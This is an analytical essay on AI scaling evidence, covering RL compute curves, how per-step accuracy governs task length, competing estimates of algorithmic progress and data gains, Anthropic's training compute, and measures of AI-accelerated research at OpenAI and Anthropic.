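Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted an S-curve to the share of new problems from the same collection that the model solved:

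**R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the score well up to 100,000.

They estimated B at about 2 for their final method. At that value, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its possible gain with four times the compute. The next doubling takes it to 94%, and the one after to 98%. A single training run can therefore improve much faster than Ord's slope suggests, and then level off much sooner.

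Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling itself from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, far more than the 0.02 by which repeated runs differed. Many other changes to the method only affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much RL compute. Spending more on pretraining and inference can therefore partly make up for a flattening RL curve.

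*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), measures how pretraining and RL interact. They chose chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Within each run, every tenfold increase in RL compute added about the same number of points, but models pretrained on more data gained more from each increase. The most efficient share of compute for RL grew with the budget, from about 20% to 28% in their fitted projection. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

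If that holds for much larger models, Ord's RL slope should get steeper as companies start RL from better models. Shen and colleagues caution, however, that their straight lines apply only where models are still far from solving the whole test.

Straight lines and S-curves are hard to tell apart during a training run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, and both fitted almost perfectly. The runs then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened, as the S-curve predicted.

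Meta and Microsoft AI both present as a success the same relationship that Ord finds disappointing. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success rates on the training problems rose in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also improved. Microsoft AI (2026) describes an RL system built for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". In a log-linear relationship, each doubling of RL steps brings a similar gain, but as Cheng and colleagues found, we can't use it to predict how much further the line will go.

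RL might also stop producing gains if it only teaches a model to choose solutions it could already find occasionally. One test is to give the model many attempts and count the problems it solves at least once. In the chess experiments, RL greatly improved the first attempt but, for the larger models, barely changed the result of 16 attempts. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics usually reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, but on a planning task called BoxNet it raised that share from 34% to 51%. The starting model therefore limits RL more on some tasks than on others.

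RL can also reduce inference compute, which a chart of accuracy against RL compute does not show. During training, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later reached higher scores by lengthening its reasoning again.

### Small errors and long tasks

All of these experiments measure success on a fixed set of problems. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such scores can make progress look slower than it is, because small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

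Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives

**H = ln s / ln p**

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
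| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. If task length doubled every year from a single step, accuracy per step would rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, which would look like slowing progress on a chart.

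Sinha and colleagues tested whether models behave this way on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning.

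All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but larger ones lasted for many more turns. Even the best model became less accurate as it went along, and its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. The model was much more accurate in later turns when they filled the record with correct answers, and made more mistakes when they inserted errors. Very large models remained almost perfectly accurate with a long, correct record, but they still made more mistakes when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

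Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in one turn. Without it, even very large models managed no more than about six. Of the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, each with 80% success. By the formula, Gemini's accuracy per step was about 99.81% and GPT-5's about 99.99%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points let GPT-5 complete tasks 18 times as long. Running a model several times and taking the majority answer helped only slightly, so the benefit came from longer reasoning, not simply from more compute.

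Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work. As Sinha and colleagues point out, doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long projects. Real agents choose between many possible actions, and they can often notice and undo a mistake.

The risk of failure can also fall during a task. In Tremlett and Ord, Ord cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton which found that agents became less likely to fail per minute the further they got into METR's tasks. If the accumulated risk grows with the square root of task length instead of in proportion to it, halving the risk makes feasible tasks four times as long instead of twice as long. But the tasks a model can finish 99% of the time would be about 4,800 times shorter than those it finishes half the time, instead of 69 times shorter. Hamilton's estimates of the 99% horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so the data provide little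 evidence about very reliable work.

Sinha and colleagues' formula also connects task length to compute. For a small error rate e per step, H at 50% success is about 0.693/e. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, e = k·C^(−a), then

**H ≈ (0.693/k) · C^a**

Task length therefore follows a power law in compute. As in the earlier power-law example, each doubling of compute adds more steps than the last, but the return per unit falls as long as a is below 1. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a at 0.454 for training compute. With this exponent, doubling the length of feasible tasks takes 4.6 times the compute. A hundredfold increase in compute makes feasible tasks about eight times as long, and one more unit of compute then adds a twelfth of what it added at the start.

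Anyone who judges progress by percentage points on short tests is therefore subject to the "illusion" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper. But the cost of longer tasks is still steep, and their length is not guaranteed to keep growing. If a model still made errors however much compute a company used, say in one of every thousand steps, it would never have an even chance of completing more than 693 steps without an error. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of such a limit, but they had at most four model sizes from any one family, too few to fit a scaling law.

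## Statistical studies of released models: compute, algorithms and data

Experiments on pretraining and reinforcement learning measure what extra compute adds when researchers hold methods fixed. Companies change their methods as they add compute, so a model released in 2026 differs from one released in 2023 in its training compute, design, training text and reinforcement learning. Several groups have tried to work out how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from using it better, based on databases that list each model's release date, test scores and estimated training compute.

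### Why compute and time are hard to separate

The usual starting point is a simple formula for a model's capability:

**score = k · ln F + b**

F is the training compute, k is the gain in score per e-fold increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods, including the data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can divide their compute by e^(Δb/k) and still reach the previous year's score. That factor is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers need for calculating effective compute.

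If ln F grows by a steady amount h each year and b by a steady Δb, the score rises by k·h + Δb a year, and only this sum can be estimated from the data. For example, if the score rises by 0.60 a year while compute grows fourfold a year (h = 1.39), k = 0.1 and k = 0.3 both fit the record perfectly. With k = 0.1, compute contributes 0.14 a year and methods 0.46, which means that methods cut the compute needed for a given score about 100-fold a year. With k = 0.3, methods contribute only 0.18 and cut the compute needed 1.8-fold a year.

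Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Real data are slightly better than the example because a few models used unusually much or little compute for their date, which helps a regression separate the effects of date and compute. If the correlation between release date and the logarithm of compute is 0.95, the standard error of k is about 3.2 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Researchers would need ten times as many models to estimate k with the same precision.

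### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the older estimates. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the standard reference became a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold over that period, or 2.5-fold a year, which people usually round to three. Whitfill has since argued that the models with the most compute also tended to have the best methods, and that correcting for this might reduce the total by a factor of ten, which would make the yearly reduction about twofold.

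In their later paper on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues avoided collinearity by estimating k separately. They took three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes built the same way, and measured how capability rose with compute within each generation. The average k was 0.168. Subtracting k·ln F from every model's score left b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the models that set new records. This gives a compute saving of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, a year.

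The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, and the three generations give different values. The last column of the table shows the rise in b divided by Epoch AI's figure for the total improvement of the best models, about 0.6 units a year.

| Generation used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly saving in compute | Share of progress from methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 50% |
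| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 67% |

The saving varies fivefold, while the share of progress that came from methods varies much less, because k is inside an exponential in the formula for the saving. The estimate of the share is therefore more reliable, though still not very reliable. With statistical error included, Ho and colleagues put the contribution of methods at anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and the saving at anywhere from none to 50-fold.

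Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. The shortfall that Whitfill and colleagues noticed among the largest Llama 3.1 models may explain the figure, since it would flatten the slope and make k too small. Ho and colleagues also tried following the models with the best methods for their date instead of those with the highest scores, and found a saving of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

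Part of the rise from threefold to sixfold comes from a change in what researchers measured. The 2024 paper used loss on text, which reflects only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), its article on Kaplan's statement, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored about ten points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. An estimate based on loss would therefore show almost no progress between the two models.

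Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses models released between 2023 and 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, the author selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction in training compute per year, and a weighted average gives 57-fold.

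The individual lines differ widely. At an index score of 50 the saving is twofold a year, while at 45 it is 30,000-fold, an estimate based on only six models released within seven months. Without the line at 45, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold, so the median is the safer number. The author expected a saving of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

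A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers had reportedly made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded the point.

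Other objections still stand. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, or may have seen the questions in training. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to inference, which this method doesn't count. Even so, the two ended up with similar estimates. The critic forecast that the training compute needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in a year.

Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Someone has to pay for the larger model first, so a 16-fold saving for followers doesn't mean that the leading companies could advance 16 times as cheaply each year. It is also a poor guide to what would happen if those companies stopped increasing their spending.

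Estimates from inside companies also have problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, up from 1.68-fold in a paper his team had published in 2020. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that such figures count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of its theoretical speed instead of 60%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they could call that a 1.5-fold improvement, but they are only using the new chips as well as they used the old ones, and the growth in compute already includes the new chips. Figures from a commenter support Byrnes. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and mostly around 40% to 55% since 2022, so better use of chips can explain very little of the efficiency gain.

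### Improvements that only pay off at scale

All these estimates are based on the assumption that an improvement in methods reduces the compute needed by the same factor for models of every size. A technique that halves the compute needed for a small model should therefore halve it for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold saving from the individual improvements behind it.

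They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed one later refinement at a time. Most refinements saved less than a factor of two. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. On easy targets the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, less than half the product of the savings from the separate changes. On a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the curves to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

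The gap widens because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−a) for the old design and to C^(−a′) for the new one. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs an amount proportional to C^(a′/a), so

**saving ∝ C^(a′/a − 1)**

If a′ equals a, the saving is the same at every scale. If a′ is 20% larger than a, the saving grows by a factor of 4^0.2, or 1.32, each time compute quadruples. With compute quadrupling every year, a researcher who compares each year's models with the old design would record algorithmic progress of 32% a year, even if nobody had a new idea after the first year.

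Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and training text similarly made little difference for small models and more for large ones, because the earlier rule's error grew with the compute budget.

At 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold total saving. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352-fold and Chinchilla's correction 3.7-fold, which leaves about 2.6-fold for everything else. These first two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At small scales, the same innovations produce a total saving of less than 100-fold.

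Algorithmic progress measured this way is partly a product of spending. The Transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM grew only because companies kept buying more compute. The smooth yearly trend in the 2024 paper may therefore come more from the steady growth of budgets, which rose about fourfold a year, than from steady discovery.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the starting point. A developer who simply scaled up the same Transformer every year would show rapid algorithmic progress relative to an LSTM, but none relative to the first Transformer. The comparison with the first Transformer is the relevant one for judging whether methods could sustain progress on a fixed budget.

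One of several critics, a commenter on Byrnes's essay, wrote that the paper by Gundlach and colleagues tests six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. The commenter listed about 15 untested ones from recent Chinese models, including a training method called Muon that by itself roughly halves the compute needed. Gundlach answered that the paper stops in mid-2023 because its purpose was to explain the 2024 estimate. That is a fair defence, but it means that the 88% is weak evidence about methods since 2023.

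The experiments were also tiny. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. Tests at that size would also miss any newer technique that helps only large models. Anson Ho raised this point too, according to Byrnes, though he accepted the main argument about his own 2024 method. Another commenter noted that the 2024 data include models trained at different dates with similar compute. In principle these should reveal genuine progress, but compute and time are so correlated that the result is very noisy.

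Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the effect but thinks it barely distorts the figures AI companies use internally. A company probably compares each new model with its own methods from a few months or a year earlier, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and another the next year with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new methods appear to reduce the compute needed 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use the new methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the true reduction is 2.5-fold.

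The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is modest compared with the uncertainty in k. But Davidson's numbers are illustrative, and he calls on companies to publish the real ones. His argument also doesn't apply to the 2024 estimate, which covers eleven years and a change of network type. The sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem. They measured k on Transformers and applied it to other recent models that are also Transformers, so the growing advantage over LSTMs can't inflate it. A newer technique that helps only at large scale could still inflate it, and they say they lack the data to check.

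### Better data or better models?

"Algorithmic progress" usually includes better training data, and data may account for most of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose one published model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with newer optimisers, normalisation and position encoding. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger dataset filtered with a trained classifier.

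Patel and Han then trained models on different combinations of recipe and data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because the lowest achievable loss depends on the data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. Adding the effects of recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer could benefit from either one alone.

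Together the gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, with annual gains of 1.5-fold from data and 1.24-fold from recipes. This annual rate is well below the estimate of sixfold a year from released models. The experiment leaves out reinforcement learning, proprietary data and unpublished methods, all of which contribute to the scores of released models.

It is also the cleanest evidence available on this question, since nobody had to estimate compute or separate its effect from that of time. But a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is ten million times smaller than one of 10²⁶, and Patel and Han themselves give reasons to expect a different balance in large models. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training data carefully, while a large model can absorb large amounts of mediocre text. Strict filtering might also leave so little text for a large model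 that developers would have to repeat it dozens of times, which hurts performance.

They also think that compute savings understate what better recipes achieved. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. Many of the most important design changes solved such problems and so made it possible to use more compute. An experiment with 10¹⁹ FLOP never runs into these problems, so it doesn't measure the benefit of solving them. This is the same kind of scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues describe, and it suggests that 3.7-fold is a low estimate for large models.

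The effect of better training data can be mistaken for the effect of better methods. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, as two openly published model families from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. A commenter on Byrnes's essay took this as evidence of large gains from better methods. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the difference.

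Byrnes also gives data a leading role in his own accounting. Nanochat, a small open-source project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing time, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from better use of the chips. He offers the split as a plausibility check, not a measurement. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, the same rate as in Patel and Han's experiment.

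If data matter this much, the supply of good text could limit progress in methods as well as the benefits of scale, because there is only one internet to filter. Patel and Han see no particular sign that developers are running out of good text, but they didn't test synthetic data, which is text generated by models to train other models. If synthetic text is a poor substitute, they would expect the main source of pretraining gains to stall.

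### Ord's constant and the exponent

Ord complains that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given quality without changing the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that he is right about the refinements since 2017. Removing four of them together raised the Transformer's starting loss, but the loss still fell at nearly the same rate. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers did make the curve steeper, though such exceptions seem rare so far.

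In the Forethought essay, Ord compares this to a computer scientist who keeps lowering the constant in front of an exponential-time algorithm, which nobody would regard as great progress. But repeated reductions compound. The exponent of the Chinchilla curve implies that halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times the compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of three every year, a developer can halve the reducible loss in about four years without using more training compute, and halve it again in the next four. If the yearly reduction is twofold, each halving takes about six and a half years.

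*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes a related reply, predicting immense growth in capabilities over the next few years even if returns are logarithmic and AI investment stops rising as a share of GDP. That forecast depends on the savings continuing, but the historical savings all come from a period of rapidly growing budgets. This makes it harder to dismiss Ord's worry that exponential inputs may be masking weaknesses in the learning algorithms.

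A better exponent would make each doubling of compute more valuable, but this dependence would remain because, as the formula for the saving shows, developers benefit only by scaling up. A lower constant looks less impressive on a chart, but it is the improvement that helps a company whose budget has stopped growing.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most leading models, but in December 2026 Kaplan gave some direct evidence about Anthropic's. He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

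A 2026 model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2023, whereas fourfold growth every year would have meant 64 times as much. With Ho and colleagues' average k, five times the compute adds 0.27 units of capability. On their scale, GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4 in 2025. If a model under 10²⁶ FLOP is at least as capable as GPT-5, compute can therefore explain only about a quarter of its improvement over GPT-4. This is a rough comparison between two companies' models, but it fits Kaplan's claim and implies a larger share for methods than the 43% to 67% in the table. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar range, attributing perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithms.

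The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the statement, Vladimir Nesov notes that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. His working guess for Fable 5 is 3 × 10²⁶. If so, compute still mattered a good deal for the largest models, and some of the cheaper models' quality may come from distillation from the expensive ones.

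Nesov earlier put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but now considers a figure about four times lower. Errors of this size matter for every study that relies on outside estimates. If researchers overestimate the compute of recent models fourfold but get older ones right, they will attribute about 0.23 units of capability to compute that came from better methods. That is most of a year's progress in methods by Ho and colleagues' estimate. If Kaplan is right that public estimates of Anthropic's compute have typically been too high, the statistical studies may have underestimated the contribution of methods.

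Anthropic has an interest in the matter. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for their strictest rules on AI developers, and since June 2026 the company has argued for lowering it to 10²⁵, as 机器之心 reports. Still, Anthropic knows the facts about its own training runs, which outsiders can only estimate.

The figure of 10²⁶ covers one training run, including reinforcement learning, but not the earlier experiments or the compute used to produce synthetic data. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, for these purposes. A company can therefore make most of its progress through better methods and keep its training runs small, yet still need a rapidly growing supply of chips to find those methods.

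## Research effort inside AI companies

In *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Tamay Besiroglu asked whether new machine learning methods take more and more research to find, a question Bloom and colleagues had asked about older technologies. To answer it, we need to measure research effort, which in AI companies now means counting people, experiments and the work of AI systems.

### Staff, experiments and AI labour

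The number of researchers grows slowest. Whitfill and colleagues used a growth rate of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff. The forum commentator dprkay guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that the number of people working on model capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and notes that new experts take time to train.

Companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, but if it keeps pace with training compute, it grows roughly fourfold a year. OpenAI's total compute has grown fast. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier.

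AI labour is the newest research input and the fastest growing. By September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's spending chart, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 of AI a day in mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. In October the median researcher used $2,400 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI's figure for the median uses list prices, and dprkay assumes running the models might cost the company a tenth as much.

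These figures measure how much AI the researchers run. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that agent runtime is not the same as discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a full workday to the total. To use these figures in the idea production function, we would need to know how many human researchers' work the agents could replace, and that number is unknown.

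### Estimates from chess and other software

Economists have estimated idea production functions for decades without agreeing on the numbers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists country-level estimates of λ, the exponent on research input, that range from 0.10 to 0.85. Estimates of β, which captures how much harder progress gets as a technology improves, range from about 1 to below zero. A negative β would mean each discovery makes the next one easier.

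Software gives a cleaner test, because programmers can measure efficiency directly. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted gains in its playing strength into equivalent savings in computation, counting 100 rating points as a twofold improvement. They measured research input by the number of tests the project's shared network completed each day, which is close to experiment compute in an AI company.

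The 255 data points for Stockfish gave estimates of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. For Stockfish it was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so doubling the amount of testing would raise efficiency about 1.8-fold in the long run.

The amount of testing had a statistically significant effect on progress (p = 0.004), though Erdil and colleagues warn that volunteers may test more when they have promising ideas. When they ran the same kind of analysis on Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, they couldn't rule out that research input had no effect. Research effort and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data amounted to about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

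A common shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works when progress has settled into its steady state, but it can easily make a young field look more productive than it will remain. For Stockfish, which had not reached a steady state, the shortcut gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, nearly three times the more careful estimate of 0.83. At 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Part of the growth above that rate came from a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

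For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for total progress and had to rely heavily on prior assumptions. They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Estimated r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
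| Logic solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Efficiency means how little computation a program needs, except in the reinforcement-learning row, where it means how little practice a program needs to learn a task.

The figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If efficiency improved at a steady rate, research productivity fell by almost half every year, compared with a fall of 6.8% a year for chips. New methods were getting harder to find, in that a fixed number of researchers would have made slower and slower progress. Even so, efficiency more than doubled each time the number of authors doubled.

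Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that counting authors leaves out the compute used for experiments. If compute had grown fourfold a year and mattered as much as the number of authors, research input would have grown about 2.75-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. That change in input would be enough to move the shortcut estimate of r for computer vision from above 1 to below it, from 1.45 to 0.91. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, which does count experiment compute, is 0.95.

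### Davidson's condition for progress that feeds itself

According to Davidson, progress speeds up by itself if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research input more than doubles efficiency. This assumes that AI systems take over all the research while the stock of chips stays the same. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input also doubles.

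The condition follows from the idea production function. If research input E is proportional to efficiency A, we can replace one with the other, which gives

**growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ−β)**

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as methods improve. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.4 and each doubling of efficiency makes progress 15% faster, so after ten doublings it is four times as fast. With the estimates for Stockfish, each doubling makes progress about 6% slower, so after ten doublings it has 56% of its original speed. In Davidson's illustrative chart, progress explodes within five to eight months of full automation if r is above the threshold of 1, and continues slowly if r is below it.

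This version assumes that AI researchers can do without extra experiments. If experiments are a separate input and their number stays fixed, only the labour part of research input grows. With Whitfill and colleagues' weight of 0.67 on labour, the threshold for r rises from 1 to about 1.5. In the table, the central estimates for reinforcement learning and logic solvers exceed this threshold, but those for computer vision and linear programming do not. If better methods also make each experiment cheaper, the threshold falls back toward 1.

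Methods that only help at scale could also make estimates of r too high. Correcting the saving in Davidson's hypothetical example from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold would lower r by about a quarter, so an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.91. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but it could easily change whether the condition holds.

### What the companies report

The condition describes research that AI systems do entirely by themselves, which the companies have not yet achieved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but people still set the priorities and judged which results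 to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than coding and experimentation.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents succeed. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

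That unevenness limits how much agents can speed up research as a whole. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at the old speed, research would go only twice as fast. Researchers can choose projects that suit the agents, but some of the slow work will remain.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and that they had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

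Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Agents may well write longer code than people do, however, and not all of his colleagues at METR agree with him. The result also depends on the weight of code relative to other work, which nobody has measured. If each has a weight of one half, eight times as much code yields 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much research. If code has a weight of one quarter, it yields only 1.7 times as much.

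Asking researchers directly doesn't solve the problem. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research also showed that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Anthropic's public and private estimates of how much AI had sped up its research also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

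### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of research at an AI company so far. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal records of benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

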